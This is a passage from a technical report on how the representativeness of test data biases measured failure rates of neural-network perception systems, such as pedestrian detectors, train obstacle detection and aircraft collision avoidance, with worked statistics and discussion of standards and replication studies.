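Goldman and Tsotsos are right that a test score cannot establish its own reliability. The test set does not reveal the covariance, and a narrow confidence interval is not evidence that the covariance is small. At the failure rates safety engineers care about, even a slight bias can be larger than the rate they want to measure. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a bias of 0.1 percentage points is ten times as large. Results from a withheld test set are therefore only as well founded as the developers' knowledge of how its images were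 selected. Sometimes that knowledge is good. Goldman and Tsotsos exempt random samples, and give the example of testing on every X-ray that a hospital took in a year, which can stand in for a random sample of the next year's X-rays at that hospital if the images change little. Most driving data fall somewhere between that case and a folder of search results.

### Judging how the model decides

Goldman and Tsotsos recommend that evaluators pay less attention to accuracy and more to how the model makes decisions. They would keep a network out of safety-critical work until people understand why it makes a given decision. People would expect a network to recognise a banana by its yellow colour and curved shape, but not a ship by the water around it. A network that relied on the water could still score well on pictures of ships at sea, so its score would not reveal the problem.

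The ship example is good, but I doubt that the proposal can replace testing, because a safety case needs a failure rate. Pai's runway-sign detector must fail on fewer than 10% of individual images, and learning that it attends to the sign's shape and colour does not establish whether it fails on 5% or 15%. Goldman and Tsotsos also admit that their standard is subjective, since people differ about what counts as reasonable grounds for a decision.

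A more serious difficulty is that researchers generally study a network's decisions by feeding it images, and those images are a sample too. Goldman and Tsotsos raise this problem when they discuss *accelerated testing*, in which engineers stress a product until it breaks. The method requires engineers to know how the product fails, and Goldman and Tsotsos ask how anyone could discover that for a neural network without testing it. They point out that tests on well-lit animals won't uncover a weakness in the dark. Inspecting how the network decides about well-lit animals won't uncover it either. A pedestrian detector might rely on legs and a head in every daytime image the engineers examine, but on reflections from wet asphalt at night.

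Inspection is much more useful for finding where a test score is likely to mislead. Once engineers find that a network relies on water to recognise ships, they can predict that it will fail on a ship in dry dock and check how many dry docks are in their data. If there are almost none, they have found a condition with a low relative chance of selection and a high chance of error, a combination that produces bias.

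## Describing the target population and measuring the sample against it

To work out a condition's relative chance of selection, an analyst needs its share of both the target population and the sample. The target share depends on what the analyst counts, how they bound and divide the population, and whose figures they trust.

### What to count

A recording can be measured in frames, encounters, hours or miles, and night can make up a different share of each. Suppose the cars in the day-and-night example do a quarter of their driving at night, when they meet pedestrians a third as often per hour as they do by day. Night then accounts for 25% of hours but 10% of encounters. Weighting the detector's miss rates by hours gives 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 10%, or 3.25%. This is well above the true 1.90% because an hour with few pedestrians counts as much as an hour with many.

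Measuring the miss rate per frame causes a different problem, because pedestrians who stay in view longer count more. At thirty frames a second, a pedestrian who waits at a crossing for half a minute while the car stands at a red light appears in 900 frames. Someone who steps out from behind a van one second before the car arrives appears in 30. The first person therefore gets thirty times the weight of the second, who is in much more danger.

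Encounters are usually the best unit for a pedestrian detector, but the analyst has to define what counts as an encounter. A detector that finds a pedestrian at 10 metres but not at 50 has succeeded if the car is crawling but failed if it is moving fast. Safety targets are also usually set per hour or per mile, so the analyst has to convert them to rates per encounter. A car that meets ten pedestrians an hour and misses 1.9% of them misses about one every five hours. For trains, Wiesbrock describes using a risk analysis to estimate how many people will be on the tracks over a given number of operating hours. The safety requirement then determines what share of them the train must detect.

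### Where the population ends

The 2023 standard ISO 34503 distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions a system is designed for, from the target operational domain (TOD), the conditions it may actually meet. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* explains that the standard allows the two to overlap partially or one to contain the other. In practice the TOD is often wider. The paper measures representativeness only over the overlap, so it excludes snow tests for a car that will never leave Singapore and real snow for a car not designed to drive in it.

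The overlap is the right population only if the car stays inside its ODD. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) requires an automated vehicle to detect whether it is within its ODD and to have a fallback for when it leaves. The detector's performance in dense fog hardly matters if the car recognises the fog at once and stops safely, but if the car drives on for a while, the people it meets during that time belong in the population. If 1% of all encounters happened in such fog, with a miss rate of 40%, the example's overall miss rate would rise from 1.90% to 2.28%.

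An ODD specifies which conditions are allowed but usually not how often they occur. This is true even of the ODD that Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) derive automatically from recorded conditions in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. Their method first merges near-identical records, then places a bell-shaped function around each remaining point and combines the functions into a score between 0 and 1. A new condition is inside the ODD if its score exceeds a threshold. The method keeps the number of visits to each point as evidence but does not use it to set the boundary, so a condition that aircraft met once counts as much as one they met a million times. An analyst who wants a target distribution has to add the frequencies.

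### Factors and categories

The analyst next chooses factors, such as weather and road type, and divides each into levels. Every combination of levels is a category. Five factors with two levels each give 32 categories, and ten factors with four levels each give more than a million.

The levels should reflect what affects the detector. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association points out that "rain" is clear enough to people, but that rain affects a car physically, for example by weakening sensor signals or reducing the tyres' grip. Light and heavy rain may therefore need separate levels. Wiesbrock proposes dividing categories until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one (the *uniformity hypothesis*). He admits that engineers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, so he recommends dividing as finely as they can.

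Multiplying the frequencies of individual factor levels does not give the frequency of their combination when the factors depend on each other, as they nearly always do. In an illustrative model by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 40% of driving is urban, 44% is at 50 km/h or less, and 30% is in adverse weather. Urban driving is slower than motorway driving, and in their model it is also more often in bad weather. Their tables imply the following shares.

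| | Multiplying the separate shares | Allowing for dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Urban and slow | 17.6% | 26.0% |
| Urban, slow and in adverse weather | 5.3% | 9.8% |

An analyst who assumed independence would set the target for slow urban driving in bad weather at little more than half its proper level. A sample with far too little such driving would then seem adequate. The mistake would matter because pedestrians are common on such roads.

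### Where the frequencies come from

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) ranks the possible sources for a distribution. An engineer should use representative real-world data if any exist, then data from a representative simulation, then a statistical assumption with a physical justification, and finally expert knowledge or an existing standard. If none of these is available, the engineer marks the distribution as undefined and investigates further. The engineer always records the source so that an assessor can trace each number.

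For driving, real-world data sources include weather services, traffic counters and digital maps. Few of them count encounters with pedestrians. A weather station records how many hours it rained, but people walk less in the rain, so the share of rainy hours has to be adjusted like the share of night hours above. Traffic counters count vehicles, and only on the roads that have them.

Accident databases over-represent dangerous conditions, so they are a poor guide to how often a condition occurs. They are better for finding conditions that nobody listed. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association uses German, American and Japanese accident data to check its catalogue of traffic scenarios for omissions.

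Logs from a company's own fleet come closest to the right unit, but they usually record only what the detector reported. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 encounters are by day and 100 are at night. The detector logs 891 of the daytime encounters and 90 of the night ones, so night makes up 9.2% of the log instead of 10%. The error is small here, but it grows with the miss rate, so it is largest for the conditions in which the detector is weakest.

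### Wiesbrock's model of a railway

Published statistics mostly describe one factor at a time, such as how often it snows or how many of a railway company's lines are high-speed. Engineers usually combine such factors in a *Bayesian network*, a graph in which each factor has a table of its probabilities for every combination of the factors it depends on. Wiesbrock argues that nobody could maintain these tables for a full ODD, because there are too many and splitting one class in two means recalculating every table connected to it.

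His alternative is a *probabilistically extended ontology* (PEON). An ontology here is a structured list of the things that can occur, with their properties and possible values. The engineer extends this list with the frequency of each value on its own (its marginal distribution) and a rough description of which values tend to occur together. Software then calculates the Bayesian network.

Wiesbrock's example is a model for testing obstacle detection on automatic trains. A track has three to seven sections, with each number equally likely. Every section has a length, a curvature and a direction, and left and right bends are equally common. Lines are urban, regional, freight or high-speed; 10% are urban and 40% are freight. The engineer gets the frequencies of the lengths and curvatures from a railway institute.

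Line type and curvature depend on each other, since high-speed lines have long, nearly straight sections and urban lines have short, curved ones. The engineer orders the line types from urban to high-speed and the curvatures from sharp to straight, then writes "linear" on the arrow between the two properties. This label makes the software more likely to pair straighter track with line types closer to high-speed.

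The software then looks for the joint distribution that best matches this description while keeping both sets of frequencies exactly as specified. This is an optimal transport problem. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose half of all sections are on slow lines and half on fast ones, and 40% of sections are curved.

| | Curved | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Slow line | 40% | 10% |
| Fast line | 0% | 50% |

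The software has put every curve on a slow line, but there are not enough curves to make every slow section curved. If the two properties were independent, 20% of sections would be slow and curved. The engineer can choose a share between 20% and 40% by adding *noise*, which moves some probability to less typical combinations without changing the row and column totals. The engineer can also set strict rules, such as forbidding snow in warm weather, and the software will fit the remaining combinations to the known frequencies of snow and temperature.

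Once the network is complete, the software can draw a random track, such as five sections beginning with a short left-hand curve. It picks exact lengths and radii from the range for each class and joins the sections with smooth transition curves. Wiesbrock adds signals, level crossings, stations, woods, weather and moving cars in much the same way.

An engineer can also use a PEON to check existing data. The engineer labels a random selection of training images with the PEON's classes and tests whether the class proportions match those in the PEON. If labelling at full detail costs too much, the engineer can merge classes, for example light, medium and dark green into green, and compare the proportions of the merged classes.

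The method makes a large model manageable, but it doesn't supply the missing knowledge about dependence. In the simplified case, the railway's statistics are equally compatible with 20%, 30% and 40%, and the choice among them depends on the engineer's description of the relationship as "linear" and choice of noise. Wiesbrock suggests checking such choices against data with correlation tests, which requires direct counts of at least some combinations. His own model leaves out certain dependencies, such as cars' tendency to slow down as they approach a crossing. He presents the railway as an illustration, and a full trial on a real AI system is still to come.

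### From distance to bias

Once the analyst has target shares $p_k$ and sample shares $q_k$ for each category $k$, a single number can summarise how far apart they are. The simplest is the *total variation distance*:

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k - p_k|$$

The total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no category in common. It equals the share of the sample that would have to move to other categories to match the target. In the day-and-night example it is half of 0.08 + 0.08, or 0.08, so 8% of the test set would have to move from day to night.

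Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also use the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which comes from information theory. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(a \,\|\, b) = \sum_k a_k \log\frac{a_k}{b_k}$$

The KL divergence becomes infinite if $b$ gives no probability to a category that occurs in $a$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, $m = \frac{1}{2}(q+p)$:

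$$D_{\text{JS}} = \frac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, m) + \frac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m)$$

With natural logarithms it runs from 0 to 0.69, and in the example it is 0.015.

The total variation distance is more useful for safety because it limits the bias directly. Let $e_k$ be the miss rate in category $k$, and assume that it is the same in the sample as in the target. The bias is then

$$\text{bias} = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\,e_k$$

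The sample has too much of some categories and too little of others. The excesses add up to $D_{\text{TV}}$, and so do the shortfalls, because both sets of shares sum to 1. The bias is largest if every excess falls where the miss rate is highest and every shortfall where it is lowest, or the other way round. Therefore

$$|\text{bias}| \le D_{\text{TV}} \times (e_{\max} - e_{\min})$$

In the example, the limit is 0.08 × 9 = 0.72 percentage points, which equals the bias. The two are always equal when there are only two categories. With more categories, the bias is usually smaller than the limit because errors in different categories partly cancel. The Jensen–Shannon divergence limits the bias only indirectly, through the inequality $D_{\text{TV}} \le \sqrt{2D_{\text{JS}}}$, which in the example allows a bias of up to 1.6 percentage points.

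If the detector performs equally well in every category, the spread is zero and the mismatch is harmless. But if the sample contains nothing from a category, the detector's miss rate there is unknown and could be as high as 100%, so the analyst has to use a much larger spread.

The assumption about miss rates within categories is strong. If the developers' few night recordings all come from well-lit shopping streets, the night miss rate in the sample may be 5% instead of 10%. The distance would still be 0.08, because it measures only differences that the categories capture.

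### When the sample stands in for the target

The target shares are themselves estimates, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a way to carry their uncertainty into the distance. The analyst starts with a prior guess $y_k$ for each category's share and a prior strength $n_0$, which says how many observations the guess is worth. After $n$ real observations, of which $c_k$ fall in category $k$, the estimated share is

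$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{n_0\,y_k + c_k}{n_0 + n}$$

Analysts rarely know how much to trust their prior guess, so the method uses a range of strengths and reports a range of distances. Suppose an analyst guesses that 30% of encounters happen at night, with a strength between 5 and 20, and then observes 200 encounters from an independent source, 20 of them at night. The estimated night share is between 10.5% and 11.8%, and the distance from a test set with 2% at night is between 0.085 and 0.098. This range reflects only doubt about the prior and excludes random error in the 200 observations, which adds a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

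The worked example in the paper has 32 categories and a suite of 1,600 invented test scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues deliberately gave the suite more of the difficult conditions, for instance by multiplying the weight of adverse weather by 1.4. Their tables imply these shares:

| | Assumed target | Scenario suite |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse weather | 30% | 38% |
| Urban road | 40% | 46% |
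| Night | 35% | 40% |
| Heavy traffic | 40% | 45% |
| 50 km/h or less | 44% | 49% |

They report a total variation distance of 0.0023 with a prior strength of 10, and a range from 0.0011 to 0.0045 for strengths from 5 to 20. They conclude that the suite is highly representative. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the share of adverse weather alone differs by 8 percentage points between the assumed target and the suite. Calculating the distance between the two over all 32 categories gives 0.106, 47 times the reported figure.

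The likely explanation is that the suite's own counts took the place of observations of the target. If $c_k = n\,q_k$, the formula for the estimated share reduces the distance to

$$D_{\text{TV}}(q,\hat{p}) = \frac{n_0}{n_0+n} \times D_{\text{TV}}(q,y)$$

With $n$ = 1,600, the result should then be tiny and grow almost in proportion to $n_0$. The reported values do this.

| Prior strength $n_0$ | Reported distance | $0.366 \times n_0/(n_0+1600)$ | $0.106 \times n_0/(n_0+1600)$ |
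|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 | 0.0007 |
| 15 | 0.0031 | 0.0034 | 0.0010 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.0013 |

The pattern fits well except at 15, where the reported value is slightly low. The level does not fit, because it requires a distance of 0.366 between prior and suite. That is more than three times what the tables give, so some other input to the published calculation must differ from the tables. Still, the paper also attributes the growth to a stronger prior pulling the estimate away from the scenario suite. Independent observations would also be unlikely to produce such small values, since even 1,600 observations drawn at random from a target with these 32 categories would typically lie about 0.05 from it by chance.

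If the target estimate does come from the suite's own counts, almost any suite would pass. A suite containing only clear, daytime motorway driving could not score worse than 20/1,620, or 0.012, and adding more of the same would improve its score. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that a badly mismatched suite would have a distance close to the maximum, but that is true only if the target estimate comes from other data. They recognise the general danger in their plans for future work, where they note that the suite and the target estimate often come from the same limited data, and that treating the two as independent can hide shared biases.

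An analyst must therefore estimate the target population from a source independent of the sample. Splitting one company's recordings in two does not provide such a source, because the halves will match closely even if no car was driven after dark. An ODD that engineers derive from recorded data, as Christensen and colleagues do, has the same problem if the recordings are also the development data.

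### Representativeness and coverage

People use "representative" for two properties. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) reviewed how scientists use the word and distinguished a sample that covers the input space from one that mimics the target distribution. In this report, the first has coverage and the second has representativeness.

A sample can have full coverage without the right proportions, or the reverse. A test set with equal numbers of images from all 32 categories covers every category but in the wrong proportions. A random sample of 500 encounters has the right proportions on average, but it has a 61% chance of containing no example of a condition that makes up one encounter in a thousand. Missing that condition would barely change the total variation distance, adding at most 0.001.

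Dividing the population more finely makes the conflict worse. With a million categories and 100,000 encounters, at least 90% of the categories are empty. The distance is then large even for a random sample, unless most encounters fall into a small number of categories. An analyst can check coverage for pairs of factors instead of full combinations and measure distance using broader categories, but the broader the categories, the less plausible it is that miss rates are uniform within each one.

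### What standards and guidance ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, lists representativeness and completeness as separate properties of data, along with others such as accuracy and the independence of data sets. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues quote its definition of representativeness, which requires that "the distribution of data corresponds to the information in the environment" and that the data be free of biases. They add that the specification requires well-defined coverage of the operational domain but leaves the boundaries between categories to more specific standards or expert judgement. The distance between the sample and the target population depends on those boundaries, so two teams could follow the specification and get different results from the same data.

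In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone into more detail. Its concept paper on machine learning, Issue 2 of March 2024, sets objectives for an applicant and describes "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways of meeting the objectives that it expects to accept. Stefani and colleagues identify three items that concern representativeness:

| Item | What it asks for |
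|---|---|
| Objective DA-04 | Requirements for the quality of training, validation and test data, including completeness, representativeness and a traceable origin |
| Anticipated MOC DM-07-2 | Evidence that the data follow the distribution prescribed for the input space, for example from goodness-of-fit tests |
| Objective DM-08 | Confirmation that the test data cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness |

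DM-07-2 sets no numerical threshold. It also refers to a *prescribed* distribution, so data can match that distribution perfectly and still differ from real flights if the applicant prescribed the wrong one. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) similarly criticizes EASA for offering only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operations into evidence about a particular network.

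These items are still guidance. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) described two further proposals. One is a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, put forward in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. The other is Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to more autonomous systems and to other techniques such as reinforcement learning. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August, according to EASA's notice (2026). Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second regulatory proposal, to apply the general framework to each area of aviation, was due in 2026. EASA's September paper does not list that proposal among the agency's recent work.

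Japan's car industry puts more weight on coverage. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association issued version 4.0 of its framework in March 2026, adding scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists. The framework starts from a principle agreed at the United Nations that automated vehicles should cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable injury accidents. Engineers use physics to work out what could disturb a car's perception, decisions or control, and turn the results into a finite set of scenarios. They then use traffic records to set the range of each quantity, such as the speed at which another car cuts in.

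The Association prefers testing against a catalogue of scenarios to driving long distances and counting failures. It cites an estimate that a company would need to drive about 11 billion miles to demonstrate safety with 95% confidence, and would have to start again after changing the system. It adds that even this much driving might miss some hazardous condition. That is a good argument for a catalogue, but even if the system passes every scenario, the engineer can't work out its miss rate without knowing how often each scenario occurs.

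### EASA's objectives applied to collision avoidance

In August 2026, Stefani and colleagues tried out EASA's objectives on two experimental neural networks that produce instructions for pilots to avoid another aircraft, one by turning and the other by climbing or descending. The factors are easy to list because they are the networks' inputs, which are numbers such as relative altitude and time to closest approach, not images. The data were 1.97 million rows from earlier flight simulations and were not designed to be representative.

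The engineer first checks each factor's distribution, then checks whether the data contain the necessary combinations of factors. The order matters because fixing a distribution means adding data, which changes the combinations. Stefani and colleagues carried out only the first step. For each factor, they chose a target distribution from expert knowledge, divided the factor's range into bins (usually 100) and compared the proportion of the sample in each bin with the target.

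They began with the chi-squared test, which DM-07-2 names, and found it useless. It rejected even the time to closest approach, which was almost perfectly uniform, as intended. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = n\sum_k \frac{(q_k-p_k)^2}{p_k}$$

so for any fixed mismatch it grows with the number of observations $n$. Suppose 9.9% of a sample's encounters are at night instead of 10%. With 1.97 million encounters the test rejects the sample, although the resulting bias in the example would be under 0.01 points. The opposite failure is more dangerous. With only 50 encounters, one of them at night, the test accepts the example's badly skewed mix of 98% day and 2% night.

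Stefani and colleagues therefore used two measures that do not grow with the sample, the KL divergence of the data from the target and Cramér's $V$, which they define as $\sqrt{\chi^2/n}$. Although they don't mention it, this $V$ is the standard deviation of the relative chance of selection across the target population. The bias is the covariance between that chance and the outcome, so it can't exceed $V$ times the standard deviation of the miss rates between categories. In the day-and-night example, that limit is 0.267 × 2.7 points, or 0.72 again.

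They also suggest a way to grade the results but stress that the grades are not regulatory limits. On their scales, the example's test set has a "good" KL divergence of 0.084 and a "moderate" $V$ of 0.267, but testing on it understates the miss rate by more than a third. A grade based on the data alone doesn't reflect how much the detector's performance varies, so a team should derive its threshold from the bias it can tolerate.

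The results for relative altitude show the difference between coverage and representativeness. The data filled 89.65% of the bins but were mostly within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, whereas the target was a broad bell curve extending 2,800 feet above and below it. The KL divergence was 1.04, which clearly fails. Part of that figure depends on the arbitrary probability of one in a million that the method gives each empty bin to keep the divergence finite. With a uniform target and 100 bins, each empty bin adds 0.09 to the divergence, but would add 0.16 if the assigned probability were one in a billion.

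Cramér's $V$ for altitude was 0.17, which counts as "good", but the published values of $V$ look too small. For slight mismatches, $V$ should be close to the square root of twice the KL divergence. This gives about 0.22 for the distance to the other aircraft, but Stefani and colleagues report 0.021. Also dividing $\chi^2$ by 99, the number of bins minus one, would produce this factor of ten. They mention such a division in their discussion, but their formula for $V$ does not include it. With the formula as written, the altitude data would score about 1.7 and fail on both measures.

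Testing one factor at a time can also miss differences in how often factors occur together, as Stefani and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 10% of encounters on the road are at night, 10% are in rain, and 5% are both. A sample with 10% at night, 10% in rain and none in both would get a perfect score on each factor, but its distance from the target over the four combinations of these factors is 0.10. The second step of their procedure would show that rainy nights were missing, but a sample with a single recording of one would pass.

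The altitude result may also reflect a flaw in the assumed target more than one in the data. Stefani and colleagues concede that aircraft in real encounters tend to be at similar altitudes, so the broad bell curve was probably wrong and the simulations may have been closer to reality. They recommend replacing the assumed distributions with ones from surveillance records of real flights.

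## Finding how the sample came to differ from the target

Comparing shares can reveal a mismatch only in listed and labelled factors. If nobody labelled how dirty the lens was, a test set from freshly cleaned cameras can match the target on every listed factor and still differ from the conditions the cars will meet. An analyst can look for such gaps by tracing how a pedestrian encounter on the street gets into the test set and asking what could have excluded it at each step. The *sampling mechanism* is everything that determines whether an encounter reaches the test set.

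### Which selections matter

Suppose one step removes a share $r$ of encounters. The detector misses a share $k$ of the pedestrians in the encounters that remain, and a share $d$ of those in the encounters that the step removed. The true miss rate is $(1-r)k + rd$, so measuring only what remains gives an error of

$$k - \left[(1-r)k + rd\right] = r(k-d)$$

This is the covariance form of the bias for a step that keeps or drops each encounter. The step adds no bias if the detector fails equally often on kept and dropped encounters, as it roughly would for the company that records only on Tuesdays. But a recorder that shuts down in hard frost drops encounters with people in hoods and thick coats, whom the detector may well miss more often.

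The dropped encounters are not in the test set, but the company may still have some of them in raw footage. If so, an analyst can take a random few hundred, have them labelled, run the detector on them and estimate $d$ in the formula.

Losses at successive steps multiply. In the day-and-night example, working hours explain why night makes up 2% of the test set instead of 10%, but several milder selections could have the same result. Suppose a night encounter is half as likely as a daytime one to happen where and when the cars drive, 60% as likely to trigger the recorder if it does happen there, and 61% as likely to survive editing and labelling if it is recorded. The product is 0.18, which is enough to reduce night from 10% of encounters to 2%. A team that examined only one step might not be alarmed.

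### From the street to the test set

| Step | Example | Likely error in the miss rate | Record to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and hours | Cars stay near the depot in office hours | Too low | GPS tracks with times, over a map of the service area |
| Sensors | Recording cars have an older camera, but staff clean it every morning | Too high from the old camera, too low from the cleaning | Hardware, software and cleaning logs for each recording |
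| Triggers | The recorder saves a clip only when a detector reports a pedestrian | Too low | Trigger rules by date, and the number of clips from each |
| Frames kept | An engineer deletes blurred frames to save storage | Too low | Deletion logs and selection scripts |
| Labelling | Annotators skip shapes they can't identify | Too low | Number and position of skipped objects, and each annotator's answers |
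| Splitting | Two drives down one street end up in different sets | Too low | Sequence and position of every frame in each set |

Most of the errors make the detector look better than it is, because dark, blurred and remote scenes tend to be harder to collect and to recognise. There are exceptions, such as when a team deliberately adds difficult cases.

The choice of recording routes can exclude nearly all of the relevant encounters from a dataset. Parthasarathy and Johansson (2020), in *Does the dataset meet your expectations?*, give the example of a pedestrian detector developed on motorway traffic alone. Less obvious gaps arise where the recording vehicle cannot go, such as an alley too narrow for a van. Goldman and Tsotsos list four conditions under which a quota sample gives a reliable estimate, and one is that people who never respond resemble those who do. For driving data, the alley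 would have to resemble the streets that the van did visit, and matching the target's share of night driving does not establish this.

The vehicle may also change the scene. Goldman and Tsotsos's catalogue of biases includes *apprehension bias*, which arises when people behave differently because they know someone is observing them. A pedestrian who notices a car with a rack of spinning sensors on its roof may stop and stare at it. That pedestrian is probably easier to detect than someone who walks out while looking at a phone.

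Sensor differences are hard to judge from descriptions. Mounting positions and image processing can differ as well as cameras. To find out how much a new camera matters, a team can mount the old and new cameras on one car and compare the detector's misses on the same pedestrians, so that differences between pedestrians don't affect the comparison. Abrecht and colleagues note that data from several kinds of sensor can still be useful, as extra variety in training or as a test of robustness.

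Triggers can distort the sample most because they may depend directly on the detector's failures. Suppose the recorder saves an encounter only if an older version of the detector reports the pedestrian. The old version misses 3% of pedestrians and the new one misses 1.90%. Two thirds of the pedestrians missed by the new version were also missed by the old one, so they never enter the test set. The new version's remaining misses are 0.63% of all encounters, and the recorder saved 97% of encounters, so the measured miss rate is 0.65%, about a third of the true rate.

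A recorder that saves the ten seconds before a safety driver takes over has the opposite effect and over-represents failures, since takeovers often follow them. Both kinds of clip are useful for finding faults, but to measure a miss rate, the team also needs a recorder that switches on at random times.

Keeping only frames with pedestrians may not affect the miss rate, but it discards the empty frames, where false alarms happen, and a car that brakes for a poster can cause a crash. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, call this problem *negative set bias*. They trained car and person detectors on six image collections, then tested each on objects from its own collection and backgrounds from all six. For three of the collections, performance fell by about 20%, which suggests that the detectors were confusing unfamiliar backgrounds with the objects.

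### Why discarding ambiguous frames flatters the detector

An annotator who can't tell whether a dark shape beside a parked van is a person or a bin may skip it, which leaves it out of the count just like an overlooked pedestrian. The example's detector has a true miss rate of 1.90%. If annotators skip 3% of encounters and the detector misses 30% of the pedestrians in them, it misses only 1.03% of the rest. Its measured miss rate is then 1.03%, little more than half the true rate.

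The best evidence that people's doubts are related to a network's errors comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, which tried to rebuild the ImageNet test set. Recht and colleagues collected photographs from Flickr and showed each to at least ten paid annotators, who selected those that matched a given label. The share of annotators who select an image is its *selection frequency*. The researchers then built three test sets of 10,000 images from the same pool, each with a different rule for how much agreement to require, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

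| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original's selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of annotators agree | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had the same source and labels, yet accuracy varied by 14 points between them, about the same as the gap between the best and worst modern networks in the study. A developer could get any result in that range by choosing how doubtful an image must be before discarding it.

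Errors can be concentrated in a small share of the images. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and let it abstain when it was unsure. The network was wrong on 7.08% of all 10,000 test images but on only 2.05% of the 85% that it accepted, so the other 15% contained about three quarters of its errors. Selecting images by the network's own uncertainty, as this experiment did, probably isolates errors better than selecting them by an annotator's doubts would. The study also used a single training run.

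Abstaining is a legitimate safety measure if the system does it in use and hands the doubtful image to a person or a slower model. Discarding the same image from a test set is different, because a car that runs the detector will still encounter pedestrians who are hard to identify.

Annotators cannot label some frames from the image alone. They can often label these by looking at later frames, when the car is closer, or at the laser scanner's measurements. The team should publish how many frames remain unlabeled and how the detector responded to them.

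### A replica that came out too hard

The first row of the table above was the real attempt at replication, and its result puzzled researchers. Recht and colleagues had matched the original dataset's selection frequencies, so the new images should have been about as clear as the old ones, but networks lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the lost accuracy to the way the replica's images were matched to ImageNet's. Ten annotators give only a noisy measurement of how clear an image is, and the raw Flickr pool contained many unclear images, whereas ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs. If eight of ten annotators accept an image from the raw pool, it may well be a mediocre image that scored too high by chance, while an ImageNet image with the same score is more likely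 to be a good one that scored too low. Pairing the two produces a replica that has the same scores as ImageNet but is harder.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins from two piles, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. The trick coins and the kept fair coins have identical records, so nobody could tell them apart without flipping them again.

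They also worked out the effect in a simplified model. In it, the true selection frequencies of the raw pool follow a bell-like curve, a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and those of the original test set follow a similar curve shifted slightly upwards. With $n$ annotators per image, the replica is a mixture of the two:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{original}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{pool}}$$

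With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, ten annotators give a replica that is 71% what its makers intended and 29% raw pool. Forty annotators would increase the intended share to 91%, but no finite number would bring it to 100%, and collecting more images would not increase it.

To test the explanation on the real data, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new annotators. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the original and 73% for the replica. The new measurements were 85.2% and 80.7%, so the replica was less clear than the original. More careful screening of the new annotators may explain why both figures rose, but not why their order reversed. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching on Recht and colleagues' data with five annotators instead of ten, and the loss of accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as the explanation predicts.

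Adjusting for the new selection frequencies reduced the average loss from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those frequencies are noisy too, and correcting for the remaining noise reduced the loss to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The remaining loss may come from other differences between the photographs or from years of tuning to the old test set.

Goldman and Tsotsos cite this experiment as evidence that models do worse on any images but their own. The reanalysis weakens that evidence, because most of the measured loss came from how the second sample was selected. The same could happen to a team that rebuilds its night test set for a new camera and matches the old set on how visible each pedestrian is. If most of the raw footage is murky and one annotator scores each frame, many of the frames scored "clear" will have been scored too high by chance, and the new camera will seem worse than it is. The team can check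 for this by having other annotators rescore the chosen frames.

### Guessing which dataset an image came from

A different kind of experiment can reveal traces of selection without researchers knowing in advance what they are. In one they called "Name That Dataset", Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of twelve collections that researchers were using in 2011 and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection an image came from. If all twelve had been random samples of the same visual world, the classifier would have been right 8% of the time, by chance. It was right 39% of the time. On images of cars cut out of their surroundings, from five collections, it scored 61% against a chance level of 20%. Cars seen from the side were overrepresented in one collection, and racing cars in another.

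Torralba and Efros also found that person detectors scored, on average, 71.1 on images from the collection that supplied their training data and 45.6 on images from the other collections (out of 100, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms). But detectors trained on one collection, PASCAL, did slightly better on the others, because PASCAL's own test images were relatively hard.

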